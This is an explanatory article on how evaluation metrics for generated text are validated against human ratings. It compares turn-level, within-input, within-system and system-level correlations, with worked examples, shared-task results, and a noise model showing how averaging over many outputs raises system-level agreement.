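# System-level and turn-level correlation as tests of evaluation metrics, and how averaging over outputs reduces noise

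## What do turn-level and system-level correlation measure?

An automatic evaluation metric gives a computer-generated text a numerical score for quality. The metric may be a formula, a trained model or a prompted language model. Researchers use metrics to compare systems, such as chatbots, translation engines, summarizers or two configurations of one model. Each system receives the same inputs and produces one output for each. Turn-level correlation measures how well the metric's scores agree with human ratings of individual outputs. System-level correlation measures the agreement after averaging each system's scores and ratings, so that each system counts as one data point. On the same data, a metric can have a low turn-level correlation and an almost perfect system-level correlation.

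The field treats human ratings as the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) reports that dialogue research teams usually save human evaluation for the end of a project. They use metrics to make the many earlier decisions about model design and training settings, so a bad metric can lead to poor choices.

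Even a plausible metric can disagree sharply with human raters. BLEU, a long-established translation metric, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, Wei (2019) sorted data from a Chinese–English test set to find BLEU's worst errors. One system translated "lanzmann wrote" correctly but left the name in Chinese characters. Sentence-level BLEU gave this output 0.707, while human raters gave it −1.245 on a scale where zero is a rater's own average. A sound paraphrase about electricity demand after two factory closures received 0.066 from BLEU and 0.355 from the raters. To learn how a metric behaves in general, rather than in extreme cases like these, researchers run a validation study, in which they collect human and metric scores for the same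 outputs and compute the correlation between them.

### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely paired scores follow a straight line. For $n$ pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Since the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, a metric on a 0–100 scale can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5, and scoring every output too high by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. A single extreme point can dominate the sums in the formula. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added the point (100, 100) to a small set of noisy made-up scores, and Pearson's coefficient was 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82.

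Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum_k d_k^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $k$. Because $\rho$ depends only on order, a metric that puts every item in the right order reaches 1 even if its scores are not linearly related to the scores it is compared with.

Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs of items. Suppose people prefer one system's translation of a sentence to another's. The pair is concordant if the metric also gives the preferred translation the higher score, and discordant if it gives that translation the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the plain version in *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) is $(C-D)/(C+D)$. Ties complicate matters, and several variants exist. A common one is

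$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

where $T_h$ counts the pairs with a tie only in the human scores and $T_m$ those with a tie only in the metric scores. (Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the human order, is a close relative.)

The choice of coefficient can change which metric scores higher. Deutsch and colleagues compare two hypothetical metrics, one noisy but roughly linear, the other perfectly ordered but far from linear. Pearson is higher for the noisy metric, Kendall is higher for the ordered one, and Spearman is high for both. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly shared task compares metrics, tended to prefer Pearson for a time. Wei gives three reasons: Pearson is more sensitive than the rank-based coefficients, its values are comparable across test settings, and a significance test exists for the difference between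 two metrics.

How the scores are grouped matters more than which coefficient is used. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 metrics under twelve measures, each combining one of three coefficients with one of four ways of grouping the scores. No two measures gave the same ranking, and the rankings diverged more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient changed.

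### Four correlations from one table

Suppose $N$ systems each respond to the same $M$ inputs. Let $h_{ij}$ be the human score of system $i$'s output on input $j$, and let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score of that output. The scores form a table with one row per system and one column per input. In this invented example, the human score comes before the slash and the metric score after it.

| System | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
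|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| B | 2 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| C | 3 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

Below, $\mathrm{corr}$ can be any of the three coefficients; the worked numbers use Pearson.

The pooled correlation ignores rows and columns and treats all the cells as one long list:

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1,\,j=1}^{N,\,M}\big)$$

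Here the list has twelve pairs of scores. Human and metric scores both average 3, the squared deviations sum to 14 on each side, and the products of deviations sum to 2, so the Pearson correlation is 2/14, about 0.14. Kendall's $\tau_b$ is similar at 7/54, about 0.13, with 26 concordant and 19 discordant pairs. Both values are close to zero, so on this evidence the metric looks nearly useless.

The within-input correlation takes one column at a time, correlates the scores across systems, and averages the results over the columns:

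$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

On input 1 the human scores are 1, 2, 3 and the metric scores are 3, 4, 5, so the correlation is 1. It is also 1 in the other three columns. This is the relevant figure for anyone who generates several candidate replies to one message and keeps the one with the highest metric score. In this example, that reply always has the highest human score too.

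The within-system correlation takes one row. For system $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

and papers usually report the average over all $N$ systems. System A has human scores 1, 3, 2, 2 and metric scores 3, 1, 2, 2, a correlation of −1, and B and C give the same value. A developer who runs only system A and searches for its weakest replies by looking for low metric scores would pull out its best reply first.

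The system-level correlation averages each row before it correlates anything:

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\{(\bar h_i, \bar m_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad \bar h_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{ij}, \qquad \bar m_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_{ij}$$

Both sets of averages are 2, 3, 4, so the correlation is 1. The within-input and system-level figures can differ because the first computes a correlation for each input and then averages the correlations, whereas the second averages the scores before correlating them. People often rate only part of the data. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the metric scores the outputs for all $M$ inputs, people rate the outputs for only $L$ of them, and the system-level correlation uses averages over those $L$ inputs.

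### Why the four numbers differ

Each score in the example is the sum of a system part and an input part. The system part is 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. In the human scores, the input part is −1 for input 1, +1 for input 2, and 0 for inputs 3 and 4. The metric's scores have the same system part, but their input part is reversed, with +1 for input 1 and −1 for input 2. Perhaps input 1 is a hard question that every system answers poorly but with many of the expected words.

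Within a column, the input part is the same for all three systems, so only the correct system part varies. Within a row, the system part is constant, so only the reversed input part varies. Averaging each row removes the input part, because its values (−1, +1, 0, 0) sum to zero. Pooling keeps both parts, so the differences between systems contribute 8 to the sum of products and the differences between inputs contribute −6, which gives the 2 in 2/14.

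A pooled correlation is thus a blend whose proportions depend on the data as well as the metric. If the three systems were twice as far apart in quality and the metric still made the same mistakes about inputs, the pooled correlation would rise to 26/38, about 0.68, while the other three figures would stay the same.

In real test sets, most pairs of outputs are ones that few people would think to compare. Deutsch and colleagues count about 18,000 translations in WMT's 2022 English–German data, which form 169 million pairs. Only 120,000 of those pairs are two translations of the same sentence, and 12 million are two outputs of the same system. In the remaining 93% or so, both the system and the sentence differ.

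The within-input and system-level figures are equal in the example only because the metric makes the same error for all three systems on any given input. Real errors also vary between systems, so those two figures differ too. Gao and colleagues' 2024 comparison includes all four correlations, averaged over 30 sets of human ratings from summarization, translation, story generation, dialogue and the description of structured data. Three of their metrics show the range: BLEU, COMET (a trained translation metric) and GPT-4 Turbo (prompted to grade outputs from 0 to 100).

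| Metric | Pooled | Within input | Within system | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.73 |
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.52 |

The GPT-4 judge's correlation with human ratings is 0.92 at the system level and 0.35 at the turn level. On average across these datasets, COMET and BLEU scores don't indicate which of a system's own outputs people liked better, but they rank whole systems moderately well.

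The figures are also computed from very different amounts of data. SummEval, a summarization dataset in the same comparison, has 16 systems and 100 articles, so its pooled correlation uses 1,600 points and its system-level correlation uses 16. This imbalance is typical, since most such datasets have between a few and a few dozen systems but tens to thousands of inputs.

### What the levels are called

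Dialogue researchers measure correlation at three levels. A turn is one contribution to a conversation, and turn-level correlation compares scores for single replies. Dialogue-level correlation compares scores for whole conversations, and system-level correlation compares average scores for whole chatbots. Yeh and colleagues define the basic test as the pooled version, a correlation between one list of metric scores and one list of human scores. A metric's turn-level and dialogue-level correlations can differ. On FED, a dataset with human ratings of both single replies and whole conversations, the metric DynaEval had a Pearson correlation of 0.319 at the turn level and 0.503 at the dialogue level.

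Translation research scores segments, usually sentences, rather than turns, and contrasts segment-level with system-level correlation. "System-level" nearly always means the correlation of averages, but the meaning of "segment-level" varies much more. *MetaMetrics* (2024) uses it for the pooled correlation, which treats all the scores as one list. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) uses it for a Kendall-like statistic that compares systems only within the same segment, and distinguishes this from ranking one global list. The WMT shared task grouped scores by source segment for most of its history, pooled them in 2021, and in 2022 reported pooled, within-input and within-system versions, all as segment-level correlation.

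Summarization has yet another set of names. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), "sample-level" means the average of the correlations computed within each document, and "summary-level" means the pooled correlation. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) also use "sample-level" for the average of within-input correlations in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, a study of how well language models fill gaps in stories.

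| Quantity | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Pooled over all outputs | no grouping, global level, summary-level, segment-level, turn-level |
| Within each input | group by item, input level, sample-level, segment-level |
| Within each system | group by system, item level, segment-level |
| Correlation of system averages | system-level |

The word "item" can mislead because papers use it differently. For Deutsch and colleagues, an item is a source sentence, so grouping by item gives the within-input correlation. In their 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues use "item level" for the within-system correlation. They also complain that some studies don't make clear how they grouped the scores.

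A "turn-level correlation of 0.4" is incomplete unless the paper gives a formula or plainly describes which outputs it compares: replies to the same message from different chatbots, replies to different messages from one chatbot, or all replies together. Without either, readers cannot safely compare the figure with a turn-level figure from another paper, even for the same metric on the same dataset.

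## Why do validation studies report both correlations?

Validation studies report both correlations because people use metrics for two kinds of decision. System-level correlation tests how well a metric compares whole systems, where some wrong scores do no harm as long as the better system gets the higher average. Turn-level correlation tests how well it scores single outputs. This matters when people use a score to decide whether to show an output to a user, delete it or train on it, because every wrong score can then do damage.

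### Matching the test to the use

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, describes how, in the mid-2000s, conference papers presented higher BLEU scores as evidence of better translation, workshops compared systems by BLEU, and developers tuned their systems' internal weights to maximize it. These uses all need correct averages over a test set. Everyday choices of model design and training settings do too, so Wei considers system-level correlation the relevant one in practice. A metric that also correlated highly on single sentences could have other uses, such as training a system directly on its scores.

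Reranking keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates, so it depends on the scores of single outputs. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, therefore counted how often dialogue metrics scored a deliberately bad reply above a human-written one. Some of the bad replies repeated the previous line of the conversation, either alone or in front of the human-written reply. On everyday conversations, the trained metric UniEval scored these replies above the human-written ones 76% of the time, and a GPT-4 judge did so 6% of the time. The turn-level Kendall correlations with human ratings of overall quality were 0.35 for UniEval and 0.56 for the GPT-4 judge. A system-level test would miss UniEval's weakness if none of the chatbots tested repeated the previous line, but a reranker using UniEval could choose such a reply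 whenever it was among the candidates.

The different turn-level correlations also suit different uses.

| Use | What the metric must order correctly | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model, tuning settings, running a leaderboard | Averages of systems or versions | System-level |
| Reranking candidates | Outputs for the same input | Within input |
| Finding one system's errors | Outputs of the same system | Within system |
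| Filtering a mixed dataset | Outputs across inputs and systems | Pooled |
| Rewarding outputs in training | The outputs that the training method compares, often several for one input | Within input or pooled |

Organizers of shared tasks now state this match explicitly. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition at a conference on spoken-language translation, uses Kendall's $\tau_b$ within each input to measure how well a metric picks the best translation. A separate system-level measure shows how well the metric ranks the participating systems.

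### Early evidence that the two tests disagree

According to *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018), research on generating text from structured data used to report one correlation or the other. Shared tasks with many systems reported system-level correlations, while teams with few systems reported sentence-level correlations instead. A survey of the field then found the published correlations inconsistent, but did not mention that some were computed over systems and others over sentences.

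In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (natural language generation), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 metrics at both levels. They used 2,460 descriptions of restaurants and hotels that three systems had generated from three datasets. Three crowd workers rated each description from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. On all three datasets, the system with the highest average scores on the word-overlap metrics also had the highest average informativeness rating.

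The metrics did poorly on single outputs. Novikova and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation separately for each system on each dataset, and the highest value was 0.33, between informativeness and the number of words per sentence. BLEU-1, which counts only matching single words, reached 0.30 for one system but 0.09 for another, and random numbers also reached 0.09. A second test compared how the metrics and humans ranked two systems' outputs for the same input, with ties allowed. The metrics matched the human ranking 31–50% of the time, while random scores matched it 25–45% of the time.

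The system-level part of this evidence is weak. Each dataset had outputs from only two systems, which allowed one comparison per dataset. The metrics got all three right, but random guessing would do so one time in eight. In one of the three, the difference in informativeness (4.91 against 4.77) was not statistically significant. Novikova and colleagues did not compute a system-level correlation, and two systems per dataset are too few for a meaningful one.

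Their error analysis suggests a reason for the weak results on single outputs. The word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the ratings among outputs that people found uninformative, but the correlation barely reached 0.2 among average and good outputs, and at most 7% of all outputs had low ratings. Both the metrics and the raters gave very low scores to an output that kept repeating "i but". But when a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", the raters gave it a 6, while the word-overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale. The human reference was "the donatello has internet", which shares few word sequences with the system's output.

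Despite the low overall correlations, Novikova and colleagues therefore recommend using metrics to find cases where a system performs badly. This advice may not apply to other tasks. Wei found nearly the opposite in Chinese–English translation, where sentence-level BLEU distinguished good translations from the rest but gave similar scores to bad and average ones.

Shimorina computed both correlations on the same data. Nine systems from the WebNLG challenge had each turned 223 sets of facts into text. Crowd workers rated the texts for semantic adequacy (whether the text conveys the facts), grammar and fluency, and Shimorina compared these ratings with three reference-based metrics, BLEU, METEOR and TER. At the system level, only one of the nine correlations between a metric and a rating was significant, the one between METEOR and semantic adequacy. At the sentence level, all nine were significant,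 with a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between METEOR and semantic adequacy and 0.49 to 0.59 for the other pairs.

Significance depends on the number of data points as well as the strength of the correlation, and the study had nine systems and about 2,000 sentences. A fairly strong correlation can miss significance with nine points, and a moderate one easily reaches it with 2,000, so significance alone doesn't show that these metrics work better on sentences than on systems. The sentence-level values are also hard to compare with those of Novikova and colleagues, who kept each system separate. Shimorina apparently pooled the systems, so differences between them can raise the correlation.

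The 2018 WMT metrics task had far more data, with 149 translation systems and 14 translation directions. Wei summarizes BLEU's correlations for translation into English as above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level. The full results, in *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018), vary more. The table shows four of the 14 directions. The segment-level statistic is the plain version of Kendall's $\tau$, computed over pairs of translations of the same sentence whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. The last column gives the equivalent share of pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as the human scores.

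| Direction | Systems | System-level Pearson | Segment-level $\tau$ | Pairs in human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 16 | 0.971 | 0.415 | 71% |
| Finnish–English | 9 | 0.973 | 0.154 | 58% |
| Turkish–English | 5 | 0.657 | 0.145 | 57% |
| English–German | 16 | 0.981 | 0.620 | 81% |

In Finnish–English, BLEU's average scores correlated almost perfectly with the average human scores. But when people clearly preferred one of two translations of a sentence, BLEU scored that translation higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even RUSE, a trained metric and the best one on these sentences, did so only 64% of the time.

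Part of the gap comes from the way the organizers measured it. They used Pearson for systems and a Kendall-type statistic for segments, so 0.973 and 0.154 are not on the same scale. The system-level figure also uses BLEU computed over the whole test set, while the segment-level figure uses a variant adapted to single sentences. Ma and colleagues wanted at least 15 human ratings per translation but could not collect that many, so some of the disagreements may be due to rater error.

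### The gap in 2025 and 2026

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics on the output of about 20 systems per language pair. At the system level, they used a form of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for how certain each ranking is. At the segment level, they took pairs of translations of the same source text and measured how often each metric ordered or tied them as the raters did. They sorted the metrics into successive groups by statistical significance, 20 at the system level and 38 at the segment level.

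A GPT-4.1 judge was in the first group for systems but the 18th for segments, and Claude 4 was in the second and 31st. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares the meanings of words in a translation and a reference, was in the fourth group for systems and the first for segments. So the best metric for ranking systems was far from the best for choosing between two translations. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong segment-level results surprising. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed.

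A metric could also do well at the segment level but detect serious errors poorly. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected catastrophic translations, which the raters had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the best possible cutoff for each metric and computed F1, which is high only if the metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. In English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, the GPT-4.1 judge scored 74% and a second human rater 86%. The character-overlap metric chrF scored only 17%, although it was in the second group for segments across all languages. One likely reason is that the segment-level measure compares translations of the same text, whereas detecting errors requires a single cutoff for all texts.

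*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, gives results from the 2026 task. The organizers had switched to a segment-level measure that correlates differences in score between translations, so the values can't be compared with those from 2025. COMET-22 in the table is a 2022 version of the trained metric COMET.

| Metric | Segment-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|
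| Gemini 3.6 Flash judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |

The strongest judges now lead at both levels. Lower in the ranking, the order still depends on the level. The Llama judge is well behind COMET-22 on segments but slightly ahead of it on systems. Simple metrics also remain much more competitive on systems than on segments. chrF trails the Gemini judge by 0.135 on segments but by only 0.034 on systems.

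Developers of new metrics don't always test both levels. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists how developers first validated well-known metrics. They tested BLEU, the summarization metric ROUGE and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, only on systems, and Prometheus, a language model trained to grade answers, only on single outputs. Anyone who wants to rerank answers with AlpacaEval's judge or rank systems with Prometheus therefore needs evidence from elsewhere.

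### Why neither correlation implies the other

The sociologist W. S. Robinson described the general problem in his 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. An ecological correlation is a correlation between group averages or percentages. Using data from the 1930 US census, Robinson found that states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. But among individuals, the foreign-born were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. Immigrants tended to live in states where the native-born population was more literate. In metric evaluation, a system corresponds to a state and its outputs to the residents.

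The sum of products in Pearson's formula shows why the two correlations can differ so much. With $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ as the averages over all outputs, it splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h)(m_{ij}-\bar m)= M\sum_i(\bar h_i-\bar h)(\bar m_i-\bar m)+\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h_i)(m_{ij}-\bar m_i)$$

The first part on the right depends only on the systems' averages, and the second only on how outputs differ from their own system's average. In the invented example with systems A, B and C, these parts were 8 and −6. Either part can change without the other, so a system-level correlation of 1 can occur with any within-system correlation from −1 to 1.

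A metric with a high turn-level correlation can also have a low system-level correlation. Suppose people score five outputs of system A as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and score the corresponding outputs of system B 0.1 higher than A's and those of system C 0.2 higher than A's. A metric gives the same scores, except that it adds 0.2 to A's scores and subtracts 0.2 from C's. Its pooled Pearson correlation with the human scores is 0.99, and its correlation within each system is 1. But the human averages for A, B and C are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, while the metric's are 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. The metric ranks the systems in reverse order because its errors of 0.2, though small compared with the differences between outputs, are large compared with the differences between systems.

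A metric can score the better output higher on every input, which makes it a perfect reranker for those outputs, and still rank the systems wrongly. For example, people might rate system A 3 points higher than system B on one input, and B 1 point higher than A on each of two others, so A is better on average. If the metric scores the same system higher as people do on each input, but always by 1 point, B gets the higher average.

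### What each combination allows

| Turn-level | System-level | What a user can do with the metric |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Compare systems and act on single scores |
| Low | High | Compare systems by their averages over many outputs |
| High | Low | Rerank, filter or look for errors, but not rank systems |
| Low | Low | Neither, without further evidence |

No fixed threshold separates a high correlation from a low one. YiSi-1 had the best segment-level result in the 2025 translation task, but it agreed with the raters on only 56% of pairs. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

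A metric with high results at both levels can lose its value for comparing systems once developers train systems on it. When Lavie and colleagues recomputed their system-level results without the translation systems that might have been tuned to automatic metrics, COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in training that system.

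BLEU typically has a low turn-level correlation with human ratings and a high system-level one. Such a metric can support a choice between systems if their scores differ enough. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings will show a significant difference in the same direction. The systems should also resemble those in the validation study. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Unlike its competitors, it was produced partly by English speakers, who had chosen among machine translations of phrases and edited the result.

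A low turn-level correlation can also reflect disagreement among the raters. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations. When they compared two translations of the same text, they agreed with the experts' final scores only 55% of the time on average, even though the final scores were revised averages of the annotators' own scores. If human scores are this uncertain, a low correlation does not prove that the metric is at fault.

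A metric can have a high turn-level correlation and a low system-level one if it favors particular systems, and some language models used as judges show this pattern. The metric may still rerank candidates from a single system well, because adding the same bonus to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. When the candidates come from several systems, the bias can determine which one ranks first. The low system-level correlation may also be due to chance if the study included only a few systems.

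When both correlations are low, human ratings or another metric are the safer choice. The exception is a metric that works on part of the scale, like those that Novikova and colleagues found useful for spotting bad outputs. A developer can check for this by having people rate a sample of the lowest-scoring outputs and a random sample for comparison.

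## How does averaging over many outputs reduce noise?

A metric can score many individual outputs inaccurately and still rank systems well, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the scores are averaged. How well this works depends on the number of outputs, the size of the errors and the differences between the systems.

### The noise model

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, define a system's quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings of its outputs. Nobody can observe that average, so evaluators estimate it from a finite sample. Let $q_i$ be the quality of system $i$. The simplest model adds a random error to every human score and every metric score:

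$$h_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = q_i + f_{ij}$$

The errors have mean zero for every system and are independent of each other, of the system's quality, and from one output to the next. The human error $e_{ij}$ includes both rater mistakes and real variation in the quality of a system's outputs, since a good chatbot sometimes writes a bad reply. The metric error $f_{ij}$ is everything in the metric's score apart from the system's quality.

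Suppose that quality has a variance of 0.1 across systems, and that the noise has a variance of 0.9 in both the human and the metric scores. Each single score then has a variance of 1. The two kinds of score share only the quality part, so their covariance is 0.1, and the pooled turn-level correlation is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{(0.1+0.9)(0.1+0.9)}} = 0.10$$

Now average each system's scores over $n$ outputs. The sum of $n$ independent errors has variance $0.9n$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $0.9/n$. The system's quality is the same in every term, so averaging doesn't change it, and the covariance stays at 0.1. The expected system-level correlation is therefore

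$$r_n = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/n} = \frac{n}{n+9}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.53 for 10 outputs per system, 0.92 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. At 100 outputs, the noise variance is 0.009, less than a tenth of the variance between systems. These correlations hold for a large set of systems; with only a few, the observed correlation can be far from them.

The metric in this example has a within-system correlation of zero, so a developer who used it to pick the best of one chatbot's candidate replies would do no better than picking at random. Yet when its scores are averaged over 1,000 outputs per system, it ranks the systems almost perfectly.

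The ability to track single outputs helps a metric little at the system level. If the human and metric errors on the same output have a correlation of $w$, the averages have a covariance of $0.1 + 0.9w/n$, and the $0.9w/n$ term shrinks along with the noise as $n$ grows. The table compares three metrics that differ only in $w$, which is also their within-system correlation.

| Within-system correlation | Pooled turn-level | System-level, 10 outputs | System-level, 100 outputs |
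|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| −0.11 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The turn-level correlations run from 0 to 0.55, but with 100 outputs per system the system-level correlations are all above 0.9.

### The Spearman–Brown formula and attenuation

Psychologists worked out the same arithmetic for mental tests more than a century ago. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. It equals the correlation between two equivalent versions of the test. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the reliability $r_n$ of a test after making it $n$ times as long, where $r$ is its original reliability:

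$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.1$ this becomes $0.1n/(0.9+0.1n)$, which equals the $n/(n+9)$ from the noise model. Systems correspond to people, outputs to test questions, and the metric and the human raters to the two versions of the test.

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for interchangeable questions, but the inputs in a test set are rarely interchangeable. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that reliability still approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives if the questions are a random sample from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, even when the questions measure many different abilities. However, their simulations show that the formula can overestimate the reliability of short tests that measure several abilities. It could also overestimate the reliability of a test set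 with a few dozen inputs that mixes small talk with factual questions.

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of outputs needed to reach a given correlation, which rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1. In the example, a correlation of 0.8 takes 36 outputs per system, 0.9 takes 81, 0.95 takes 171 and 0.99 takes 891.

The Spearman–Brown formula fits the example because the metric and human scores are equally noisy. A second formula of Spearman's covers unequal noise. It describes attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it in this form:

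$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free averages would have, and $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and metric averages. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes that uses the same correction, explains that independent noise does not change, on average, the covariance in the numerator of a correlation, but increases both variances in the denominator. In the example, $r_{\text{true}}$ is 1 and both reliabilities are $n/(n+9)$.

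Noise in the human ratings therefore limits the correlation that any metric can reach. Suppose people rate 100 outputs per system and the metric scores 1,000. The reliabilities are then 0.917 and 0.991, and the expected correlation is 0.95. Scoring a million outputs with the metric would raise it only to 0.96, because the human averages would be as noisy as before. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is below 1 because the metric overrates some systems and underrates others, more outputs cannot raise the expected correlation above $r_{\text{true}}$.

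Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse and divide an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_h R_m}$ to estimate the true one. This works badly when the reliabilities are low, so averaging over more outputs is safer. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation, based on realistic values from psychological tasks, in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1. In the example, correcting the turn-level correlation would require dividing it by 0.1, which would multiply any sampling error by ten.

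### The chance of ranking two systems correctly

Often a developer has only two systems and wants to know which is better. Let $d$ be the difference in their quality and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in a single metric score. Each system's average over $n$ outputs has noise variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has noise variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The noise in an average of many scores is approximately normal, so the metric gives the better system the higher average with probability

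$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table gives this probability for two gaps, assuming normal noise throughout. In the running example, a gap of $0.33\sigma$ equals one standard deviation of quality across systems.

| Outputs per system | Expected system-level correlation | Right order, gap $0.1\sigma$ | Right order, gap $0.33\sigma$ |
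|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 53% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 59% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 76% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 100 outputs, the expected system-level correlation is 0.92, but the metric still misranks a close pair of systems about one time in four. The correlation is high because most pairs of systems are much further apart. A developer who compares two versions of one model usually has a close pair, so the correlation can make the metric seem more reliable than it is for that comparison.

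Because the gap is multiplied by $\sqrt n$, ranking two systems equally reliably when the gap is half as large takes four times as many outputs. For a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, each system needs about 540 outputs if the gap is $0.1\sigma$ and about 2,160 if it is $0.05\sigma$. A metric can usually score that many easily.

Large translation test sets already remove most of this noise. Wei and Jia studied 261 systems from the 2016–2019 WMT tasks, with roughly 1,300 to 5,100 outputs per system. They used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the existing data with replacement thousands of times. BLEU ordered 14.1% of the system pairs differently from the human ratings. Only 0.7 percentage points of this error came from the limited number of outputs that BLEU scored, and most of the rest came from system-specific bias.

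### Scoring both systems on the same inputs

As in the example with systems A, B and C, part of a score can depend on the input alone. Let $b_j$ be this part, such as the difficulty of a question, and $g_{ij}$ the noise that remains:

$$m_{ij} = q_i + b_j + g_{ij}$$

If two systems respond to the same input, the difference between their scores is

$$m_{1j} - m_{2j} = (q_1 - q_2) + (g_{1j} - g_{2j})$$

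and the difficulty $b_j$ has dropped out. If they respond to different inputs, it stays in, and one system may simply have had easier questions. When a share $s$ of the noise variance comes from shared difficulty, using the same inputs cuts the noise variance of the difference from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $2(1-s)\sigma^2/n$. With $s = 0.5$ this is as good as doubling the number of outputs, and the 76% in the table rises to 84%.

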